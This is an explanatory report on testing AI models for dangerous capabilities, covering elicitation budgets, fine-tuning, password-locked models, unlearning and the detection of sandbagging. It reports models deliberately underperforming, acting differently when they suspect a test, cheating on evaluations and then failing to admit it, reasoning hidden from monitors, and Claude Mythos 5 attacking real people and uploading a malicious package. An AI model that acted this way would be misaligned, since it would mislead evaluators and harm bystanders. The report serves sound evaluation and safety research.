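A larger budget helps little if the scaffold wastes it. ARC Prize ran the same model in two setups on ARC-AGI-3, its set of harmless, unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup at a cost of $24,200, and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models at a cost of $4,100, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

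ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an account of the preceding model, explains the difference. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the adapted setup preserves its private reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum reasoning effort and 96.7% on the adapted setup with reasoning switched off, so more reasoning did not make up for losing the results of earlier reasoning.

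OpenAI had found the problem that summer. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results support its finding.

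ARC Prize reports both setups because the standard one compares companies' models on equal terms, while the adapted one is closer to what users get. OpenAI's own products use the same two settings as the adapted setup. A capability certificate concerns what users can get from a model, so it should be based on the best setup available to them.

### Where more effort finds little

A larger test budget does not always reveal more skill. Older models tend to level off early, which suggests that a modest budget can be enough to test a weak model. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found diminishing returns and eventual plateaus among models from every release period. The analysis covers mainly reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, and it compares the top scorers at each level of token use rather than giving one model increasing budgets.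 Its results are therefore compatible with the steady gains on the institute's simulated networks, where a model has much more to explore. The paper also found that the budget at which scores peak has generally grown over time, so a limit that was adequate for last year's models may be too low for this year's.

Feedback seems to explain much of the difference between tasks. A model can run an attack and see whether it worked, but it cannot test medical advice on a patient. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it did not. Even within computer security, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of offensive and defensive agents, found that larger budgets raised scores on hacking challenges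 but brought no meaningful improvement on a set of defensive investigations.

A flat curve on a test without feedback can be misleading, though. McFadyen and colleagues warn that the HealthBench result may reflect their scaffold or the automated grader as well as the models' knowledge. In real use, a person may also supply the feedback that the test left out, for example by trying a model's laboratory instructions and telling it what went wrong.

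Testers can also make a model look more capable than it is. If they repeatedly adjust a scaffold on the same tasks they use for scoring, it may suit those tasks and little else. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects scaffolds built for a benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The institute's checklist guards against the same error with an instruction to staff to avoid data leakage, which happens when material from the scored tasks gets into the tuning.

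Generous scoring can also inflate results. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its answers was correct. In the version without feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks when they counted only the first or the last answer. Crediting any correct answer suits hacking, where the attacker can see which attempt worked, but it suits medical or biological advice less well, because a user may not know which of several answers to trust.

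### Plotting success against budget

Both of the institute's recent studies recommend reporting a model's score as a curve over a range of budgets. For a capability certificate, testers could proceed as follows:

1. Set a ceiling on tokens that covers what the attacker named in the claim could afford, and check that it is high enough for the longest task. If a skilled person would need 20 hours, 2.5 million tokens is almost certainly too few.
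2. Improve the prompts and scaffold on separate practice tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons.
3. Run several independent attempts at each scored task up to the ceiling, and record the token count at each success or milestone.
4. Plot success against budget, with the budget on a logarithmic scale.
5. Measure whether the curve is still rising at the ceiling. If it is, raise the ceiling or withhold any claim that the skill is absent.
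6. Publish the curve, along with the scaffold, the tools, the number of attempts and the feedback the model received.

One set of long runs is enough to plot the success rate at every budget up to the maximum tested, since a success at 8 million tokens also counts as a success at every larger budget. Choosing that maximum is harder. Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that won't succeed. An attacker gets the best value at the lowest point, and testing up to that budget makes good use of limited money. But an attacker determined to break into a particular network may spend well beyond it, so a claim that a model lacks a skill requires testing at larger budgets.

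For the slope, McFadyen and colleagues take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it to a rate per tenfold increase:

> slope at the ceiling = (score at the ceiling − score at half the ceiling) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The researchers call growth weak if the success rate rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which allows about 0.3 points for the last doubling (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). This standard is strict, because with five attempts at each of the institute's 71 hacking tasks, one success is worth 0.28 points, and two successes gained in the last doubling are enough for the curve to count as still rising. All ten models that the researchers examined on these tasks failed the standard at 50 million tokens. With only 12 tasks, a single late success would be enough to fail a model, and the absence of one could easily be luck.

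A curve that stays at zero is the hardest to interpret. On The Last Ones, a plot of completed attacks would have stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens, so a tester applying the slope rule at 20 million would have found no growth. The rule is therefore safe only when the score counts partial progress, or when the token limit is well above what the task's length implies. The institute is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for this purpose, and to find ways to predict the results of runs with large token budgets from runs with small ones.

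Testers who cannot afford to keep testing until the curve flattens can still publish a narrower finding, such as "no success in five attempts of 50 million tokens each". The developer would then have to explain why an attacker would stop at the same point, and that is harder to explain as prices fall.

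## Training the model to bring out what prompting misses

A model with a large token budget and a good scaffold can still score poorly because nobody has found the prompt that brings out the skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Because testers can't try every prompt, they may fine-tune the model on the task before declaring a skill absent, so that a good attempt no longer depends on the wording.

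In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, called demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or program grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning can therefore be used even when nobody can do the task well enough to demonstrate it, as long as a person or program can recognise success.

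As with tuning a scaffold, the tester must not score the model on the problems used for training. Testers usually keep three separate sets of problems, one for training, one for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, and one for the final score.

### Models with a known hidden skill

If a model still fails after fine-tuning, the tester usually cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or the training failed to bring it out. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by deliberately hiding skills in "password-locked" models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. A tester without the password tries to recover the hidden performance, and the score with the password shows how much there was to recover.

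The main experiments covered writing code, solving math problems, explaining bugs, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. For code, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters (individual weights) imitated Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion. The researchers used 10% of the problems to train the weak model, 40% to lock the strong one, 30% for elicitation, and 20% for the final score.

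On tasks with long answers, training on a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training could unlock skills that the researchers had locked with a different password. Training was not very effective when the demonstrations came from an area the researchers had not locked, so a tester who trains only on a harmless neighbouring subject may leave skills in the dangerous one hidden.

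Poor demonstrations were a more serious problem. When the researchers trained the locked model on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, it often still performed far worse than it did with the password, however many answers they used. They noted that Anthropic had tested Claude 3's dangerous capabilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on code and bug explanations without any demonstrations. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B so closely that it rarely gave a correct answer to reward.

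A naturally hidden skill may be harder to recover than these. In a small experiment, toy models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as those locked afterwards.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, tested password-locked models and added a second kind, "circuit-broken" models, whose training disrupts their internal activity when the password is missing. The study compared how well solved examples in the prompt, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning brought out the hidden skills. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), summarizing the study in *Exploration Hacking*, write that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

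In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tried a wider range of methods on the same two kinds of model and got a less clear-cut result. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. A "base" model has had only its initial training, and an "instruct" model has also been trained to follow instructions.

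| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
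| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, putting five examples in the prompt worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning, the reverse of what the earlier work would suggest. This may be partly because some of the study's runs trained on only four or sixteen examples, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. The researchers' own method was the most consistent. It trains only the attention heads (the components that move information between words) whose connections to related heads weaken most when the model underperforms.

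Niyigaba and colleagues also instructed four ordinary open models to answer badly and then tried to undo the instruction. Fine-tuning all the weights raised Mistral-24B's MMLU score from about 24% to 68%, while examples in the prompt lowered it to 16%. For Qwen3-32B, examples in the prompt raised the score from 27% to 73%, while fine-tuning reached only 64% on average, varying by about 19 points either way between runs. A tester who tried one method once could easily have missed most of the skill, so it seems wise to try several methods, repeat the training and report the best score. The four models, from 2024 and 2025, are newer than the ones Greenblatt and colleagues used but well behind the leading models of 2026.

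### When training sets an upper bound

Joshua Clymer's post for Redwood Research lists three conditions for treating the score after training as an upper bound. A model that would underperform on the test must also underperform on the training tasks, or the training has nothing to correct. The training signal must penalise that underperformance. The training must also converge, meaning that it removes the behaviour it penalises.

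Suppose a developer splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between a training set and a test set. If colluding with another AI is one of the test tasks, a model might deliberately underperform on that task alone, and training on the five tasks in the training set would not correct this. Making the two sets more alike reduces this risk but makes it more likely that the training teaches the skill. A model may also notice that it did not write the demonstrations. It could then imitate them during training and still underperform when it writes its own answers. One remedy is to insert human text into the model's own writing at irregular points, so that the model cannot predict which words are its own.

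The training signal fails when no human can demonstrate or recognise the best performance. Imitation then pulls the model towards the human level, and reinforcement learning may teach it to exploit the grader's mistakes. This can happen before a model is better than people overall. Clymer notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like a person could make them worse. People can partly compensate by taking longer, for example by spending a week judging something a model produced in five minutes. Good performance is easier to recognise in hacking, where success is easy to check, than in a research plan, whose flaws may take months to appear.

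*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, by Emil Ryd and colleagues, tested this problem on models trained to sandbag in mathematics, science and competitive programming, using supervisors too weak to check the answers fully. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reliably brought out the models' abilities. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led the models to exploit the scoring, according to MATS, the research programme behind the study. Supervised fine-tuning alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. The combination depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* adds that the tasks were short and single-step, and that sandbagging instilled by narrow training may be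 more superficial than sandbagging a model develops by itself.

Training can fail to converge because good demonstrations are expensive and the tester has too few. If a model underperforms on only a few tasks out of thousands, the penalty may be too small to change its behavior. Clymer also worries that a model that learns as it works might become skilled over a month of use in a way that no practical training run could reproduce.

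Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can reward only what the model tries. Jang and colleagues built a coding model that passed about 65% of test cases normally and about 20% when it saw a sign of a safety evaluation. In the most strongly locked version, reinforcement learning did not recover the lost performance, but about 100 steps of supervised training on good solutions from a smaller model did. A tester may not have such solutions for a skill that no trusted model or person possesses. Clymer suggests that people could instead propose strategies the model has not tried and check that it attempts them properly.

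### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge by "unlearning", which is further training intended to make a model forget particular facts. A low score afterwards may look like good grounds for a capability certificate, but the facts could still be in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to find out:

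1. Choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on some of the facts.
4. Test it on the rest.

If the model now answers the remaining questions, the retraining cannot have taught it the answers, so they must have survived the unlearning. Deeb and Roger used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing, mainly with Llama 3 8B. They measured the result as a ratio:

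> recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tested. As a control, they invented people with random birthdays and took a model that had not been trained on any of them. After training on some of the birthdays, the model scored at most 31.2% on the others, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

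Two of the three methods did much better on facts the researchers had first added by fine-tuning, with recovery rates below 35%. A developer who tests unlearning on recently added facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on older knowledge. Deeb and Roger also caution that a low recovery rate does not prove the information is gone. Their test suits separate facts better than a skill such as coding, since practice on some coding problems naturally helps with others.

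*K-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark covering 13 unlearning methods, raises the same concern. It warns that methods that leave the weights unchanged may suppress a model's answers without removing the underlying knowledge. The 88% figure may not apply to newer methods, but a developer who uses one should still try retraining the model before claiming that the knowledge is gone.

### Did the training reveal the skill or teach it?

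If a model passes a test for a dangerous skill only after fine-tuning, its developer may object that the training taught it the skill. This objection doesn't apply if the model still fails. Any teaching could only have raised the score, so failing after serious training is stronger evidence that the model lacks the skill than failing without that training.

If the model succeeds, the objection that the training taught it the skill hardly matters when its weights are published, because users can train it themselves. The objection does matter when customers can use the model but not train it, because a test that taught the skill would overstate what they could get from the model.

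The training method alone does not show whether training brought out a latent skill or created a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can pass on behaviour the model would never have produced, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen behaviour it already had. Several other checks are more useful.

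A skill that appears after training on a handful of examples was probably already in the model. *Bits That Count*, a study presented in 2026, found that a single example can often bring out a large share of a model's best performance when the skill is latent. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched the reasoning performance of OpenAI's o1-preview after fine-tuning on just 1,000 samples. The paper argues that the model could already reason and that fine-tuning taught it to write its reasoning out.

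Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measure. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The tester then subtracts the finished model's average loss on new examples and adds up the differences:

> excess description length = sum over all training examples of (loss before training on that example − final test loss)

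In an invented example, two models start by guessing on four-choice questions, a loss of 2 bits per question, and finish at 0.3 bits after 100 examples. The first reaches 0.3 after two examples, so its loss above that level totals 2 × 1.7 = 3.4 bits. The second improves steadily, so it averages 0.85 bits above that level and absorbs about 100 × 0.85 = 85 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first looks as if it already had the skill. The measure still needs interpretation, because Donoway and colleagues show that one example can reveal a simple rule and that a model may improve quickly at first just by learning the answer format.

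If training on one subject raises scores on an unrelated one, the training examples cannot have supplied the second subject's content. The experiments with password-locked models and the unlearning test both rely on this reasoning. It works best when the tester can be sure that the two subjects have little content in common.

**Does a weaker model improve as much?** The tester can give the same training to a weaker model, or to one that never had the relevant knowledge. If that model's score rises to a similar level, the examples probably taught the skill. Deeb and Roger used the invented birthdays for this comparison. A smaller rise is harder to interpret, because weaker models may also learn more slowly.

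The number of parameters that have to change may be another clue to whether an ability was latent or new. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap that fine-tuning closes. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 27B to express distress, which it was already known to do. Changing 5% of the parameters worked about as well as changing all of them. Teaching it to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, took at least 25%. These are habits rather than skills, so it is unclear whether a latent hacking ability would differ from a new one in the same way.

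### OpenAI's release of gpt-oss

OpenAI used worst-case fine-tuning to help decide whether to publish the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work, which focused on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

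The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero. They then trained one version on biology with a web browser and another on 264 hacking challenges with a command line. For hacking, they kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training. They also blocked websites that contained solutions.

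OpenAI compared the results with o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold in both areas, and with open models from other companies. In biology, training improved many scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. On SecureBio's outside tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

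Training made little difference to hacking. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Other methods, including supervised fine-tuning, added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

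According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do. These findings contributed to the decision to publish.

This is much better evidence than a test of the model as released, which would mostly have measured its refusals. The biology result is also fairly persuasive because OpenAI trained for the dangerous skill, using expertise that few attackers could match. The hacking result seems less reliable. Many of the failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early. A better scaffold might correct these, and OpenAI acknowledged that its scaffolds were simple. OpenAI also had few examples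 for some skills, and none of previously unknown flaws in real software.

The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. OpenAI did not give those models the same training, so it probably underestimated them and overstated gpt-oss's advance over them. That error favours caution, but a comparison of this kind measures only the risk added by one release. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small advances could still carry open models past the High threshold.

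## Checking whether the model underperforms on purpose

A model may fail a hacking test because it cannot hack, because the tester chose a poor prompt or scaffold, or because it openly refuses the task. A model that sandbags attempts the task but deliberately does worse than it could, so its test record can look much like that of a weaker model doing its best.

A certifier should handle deliberate underperformance differently from poor elicitation or refusal. A better scaffold usually helps a poorly elicited model, and a tester can see a refusal and try to get past it. But a model that holds back on one hacking challenge will probably hold back on the next hundred for the same reason, so more challenges of the same kind would only make the tester more confident in a score that is too low.

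Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, says that a person could instruct a model to sandbag, or the model could choose to, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. Developers could also cause sandbagging by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of unlearning that only suppresses knowledge, and of training against refusals that stops a model from refusing openly but leaves hidden underperformance. A certificate would be just as wrong in these cases, even though the underperformance is only loosely "on purpose".

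### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether people could catch a sandbagging model. One team built five models, two that sandbagged and three that were honest. A second team had to work out which ones sandbagged, without knowing how the first team had made them.

The sandbagging models were password-locked, so the builders could prove that the hidden skill existed. Each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one task. The honest models could not score more than 5 points below the models they were built from. Some models of both kinds had harmless odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, which tested whether the investigators would raise false alarms.

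The tasks covered general reasoning, coding, hacking, difficult science questions and tic-tac-toe. For comparison, the investigators had one weaker model they knew to be honest. They estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging, overall and on each task. To win, they had to assign a probability of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to every honest model, and support each accusation with evidence a referee could follow.

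They first had 160 person-hours without any training methods, then 80 more in which they could fine-tune the models. The table shows their overall probabilities at the end of each phase.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking | 93% | 49% |
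| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident anyone should deploy. Their probabilities are probably more extreme than their real beliefs, since the rules rewarded extreme answers, but their ranking of the models was still poor.

Reading the transcripts did not reveal that Cedar was underperforming on purpose, and it made honest models look suspicious. Yew was a copy of the trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators expected a more capable model, so they became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. An automated reviewer thought Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions was suspiciously close to 50%.

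The investigators also tried solved examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses, hoping that only a sandbagging model would improve much. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did. The prompts that helped also varied between honest models, so the comparison model didn't reliably show how much improvement was normal.

Deception probes were the most informative method in the first phase. These simple classifiers estimate from a model's internal activity whether it is being dishonest. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's habit of using double negatives and did not work on Oak at all. The investigators could not tell which readings to believe, so they largely set aside the evidence that would have identified Cedar as underperforming on purpose.

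### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the investigators fine-tuned Cedar on a transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving one of the test problems, then ran the test again. Cedar scored higher than it had with its password, and its scores rose most on the tasks where it had been hiding the most ability.

The investigators ran out of time before they could do this for the hacking task or for Yew. They trained Oak on demonstrations of reasoning and coding and saw no improvement in its hacking, so they became less suspicious of Oak, although they had been right to suspect it. After the game, the researchers found that a single hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. One demonstration was therefore enough to recover the full hidden performance of both models, provided it came from a task on which the model was sandbagging. Training against refusals reduced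 them almost to zero but recovered none of the hidden performance, and test scores mostly declined.

Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. Almost every model became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the demonstrated moves. Even Oak's jump overstated its sandbagging, since the password had raised its hacking score by only 13 points.

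This makes sandbagging easier to remove than to detect. AISI's summary of the study, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, recommends further work on detection because a model that sandbags may deceive people in other ways. That risk matters a great deal if the worry is a model acting on its own, but a certifier making a claim about misuse has less need to detect sandbagging. If Baobab gains 10 points after training, the certifier can use the higher score without deciding whether Baobab had been hiding anything.

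Training the model on correct demonstrations is not always possible. Testers may have no such demonstrations for a long, open-ended task, such as planning a research project. Outside evaluators also often lack the access needed to train the model.

### From built models to natural ones

The game shows that a capable model can pass for a weaker one when competent people examine it. Ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, and one team of investigators are too few to show how often that would happen. The game also provides no evidence that a model would sandbag unless somebody trained it to.

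In a later commentary, Jordan Taylor and Joseph Bloom, two of the researchers, discuss how their models might differ from a natural sandbagger, meaning a model that came to sandbag by itself. The builders directly trained their models to underperform, so the models never had to think about when or how to do it. A natural sandbagger would probably have to reason about this, and a tester might read that reasoning. In the practice game, where some models had learned from instructions to do badly, the investigators caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. But Taylor and Bloom warn that a natural sandbagger might adapt to resist elicitation, whereas password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock.

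They also concede that a password-locked model has the same structure as a poorly elicited one, because both do better once someone finds the right input. The training result may therefore apply as much to ordinary weak elicitation as to deliberate underperformance. This makes it more useful to a certifier, who has to correct for both, but weaker evidence about scheming.

There is little sign so far that models sandbag without being prompted to. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on research on more than 30 leading systems. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), the report found that models could sandbag when prompted, but gave no evidence that they attempted it unprompted. More recently, Anthropic reported in an assessment covering Claude Mythos 5.1 that its monitoring had found no instances of sandbagging.

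Some experiments come closer to the spontaneous case. *What Lies Beyond Perception* describes one by Tice and colleagues (2025), who told Mistral Large to do its best on a set of maths problems but let it find a developer's note that gave it a reason to score badly. The model underperformed, then returned to full performance when the researchers deleted a phrase about monitoring its answers. They did not establish why. The researchers had written the note themselves, but they had not instructed the model to do badly, so "prompted" and "spontaneous" underperformance are probably two ends of a range.

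There is also less reason now to expect a natural sandbagger to reveal itself in its reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are declining. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are declining faster than the researchers had expected. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing down any steps. The hardest problems it solved would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for the hardest that the best earlier model could solve, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model that can do that much work unseen might also be able to decide to underperform without writing the decision down, though nobody has shown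 that one does.

### Models that suspect a test

A model would have to recognise tests to underperform only on them, and current models often suspect that they are being tested. In AISI's pre-release tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

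Anthropic's own measure is narrower. It uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and counts only the transcripts in which awareness of a test appears to have shaped a particular choice. The figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report which way those choices went or how large the effect was. Without that information, it is hard to know how much to discount the results.

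A model that often suspects it is being tested may still be unable to tell a test from real use. If it suspected a test in every conversation, including the real ones, its suspicion would not help it decide when to hold back. It therefore helps to measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use, as well as how often it wonders whether it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both in four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

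Awareness of being tested can also change what a model chooses to do without making it underperform. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment shows a change in Fable 5.2's propensity to take the shortcut, but it does not show that the model hid any skill.

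In hacking tests, models have sometimes used their skills more freely when they believed they were being tested. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and then attacked them. Anthropic reported that in a separate incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation while it went to "extensive lengths" to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. These are serious alignment failures, but they provide little evidence that awareness of being tested lowers hacking scores.

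AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). This is also evidence against sandbagging, since models that break the rules to raise their score on a test are probably not trying to lower it. But the study suggests that sandbagging could be hard to detect. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they identified it and called it wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned it in their reasoning. Asking a model whether it sandbagged would probably be no more reliable.

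None of this rules out a model that holds back on biology while trying its hardest at hacking. Redwood Research has argued that current tests of covert abilities are weak because models are probably aware of the tests, may not have been prompted or trained well enough to show their full ability, and could plausibly underperform on purpose. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, for example by starting scenarios from real internal transcripts, but it also plans to keep other arguments so that its safety case does not depend on realism alone.

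### When no behavioural test can help

In *What Lies Beyond Perception* (October 2026), Ahmed Mahran proves that if a strong model could imitate a weaker one perfectly, no test of its behaviour could expose it.

Mahran describes a model by the inputs it cannot tell apart. Two inputs s and s′ belong to the same "cell" for a model A if A perceives them as identical, written P_A(s) = P_A(s′). The cells together form a partition, which is a division of all possible inputs into groups that do not overlap. A's behaviour, β_A, consists of perceiving an input and turning that perception into a reply:

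> β_A(s) = E_A(P_A(s))

Now take a weak model C and a strong model B that can tell apart every pair of inputs that C can. The argument then runs as follows:

1. For any input, B can work out which of C's cells it falls into.
2. B can give the reply that C gives to every input in that cell.
3. B and C then reply identically to everything, so β_B = β_C.
4. A tester who sees only replies gets the same evidence from both, however many questions they ask and however they choose them.

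For example, C might be unable to tell a sound program from one with a subtle flaw, and call both safe. B can see the flaw but can also call both safe. C cannot imitate B's correct answers, because it would have to give different answers to two programs that look the same to it. Mahran therefore concludes that a safety case based only on behavioural tests has to assume that the model is cooperating.

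The proof depends on several assumptions:

- A reply depends only on the current input, with no memory carried over from earlier questions. Mahran treats any randomness as part of the input.
- B knows how C would reply and can compute the reply. The theorem shows that a suitable rule exists, not that a real model could find it or run it.
- The imitation is exact. If it is not, a tester can catch the difference, but only on a question they actually ask and only if they can perceive that the two replies differ. Even then, they learn that B is not C, not that B is hiding something.
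- The tester observes an unchanged model from outside. Fine-tuning a model or adding noise to its weights produces a different model, to which the result does not apply.

The central result assumes exact imitation, which makes it nearly true by definition, since two models that always behave alike will look alike. It is still useful to a certifier because it means that, in this case, harder questions and better scaffolds cannot show whether a model is underperforming on purpose. Mahran also shows that a tester who treats failure as a sign of concealment can flag models that are really weak while missing a skilled imitator. The first phase of the auditing game had a similar result, with Yew at 95% and Cedar at 25%.

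### How imitation could fail in practice

Exact imitation is a hard condition to meet. Mahran cites experiments by Li and colleagues (2025), who asked models to sandbag while an AI monitor read their reasoning and answers. Even when the models knew about the monitor and tried to hide the sandbagging, the monitor approved only 16–36% of the successful attempts. Most of the models also became worse at sandbagging when they tried to hide it.

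A real certifier can also make comparisons that the game's investigators could not, since they were barred from comparing the five models with one another or trying to identify the models they came from. A developer knows how its earlier models scored and how much computing power went into the new one. In an invented example, a developer's last three models solved 20%, 35% and 50% of a set of hacking challenges. The new one is much better at programming and mathematics but solves only 15%. Either something has gone wrong with the test or the model is not showing what it can do. A model that held back on everything would look like a failed product, and customers would notice if it did much better for them than it had in testing.

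This seems a good reason to doubt that a large, lasting deception would go unnoticed, but the auditing game provides no evidence either way. Models that aren't sandbagging can also have uneven skills, especially if the developer has filtered dangerous material out of the training data. A break in the trend is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of sandbagging. A small shortfall could also be hard to distinguish from normal variation between models, and a few points can matter when the score is close to a threshold.

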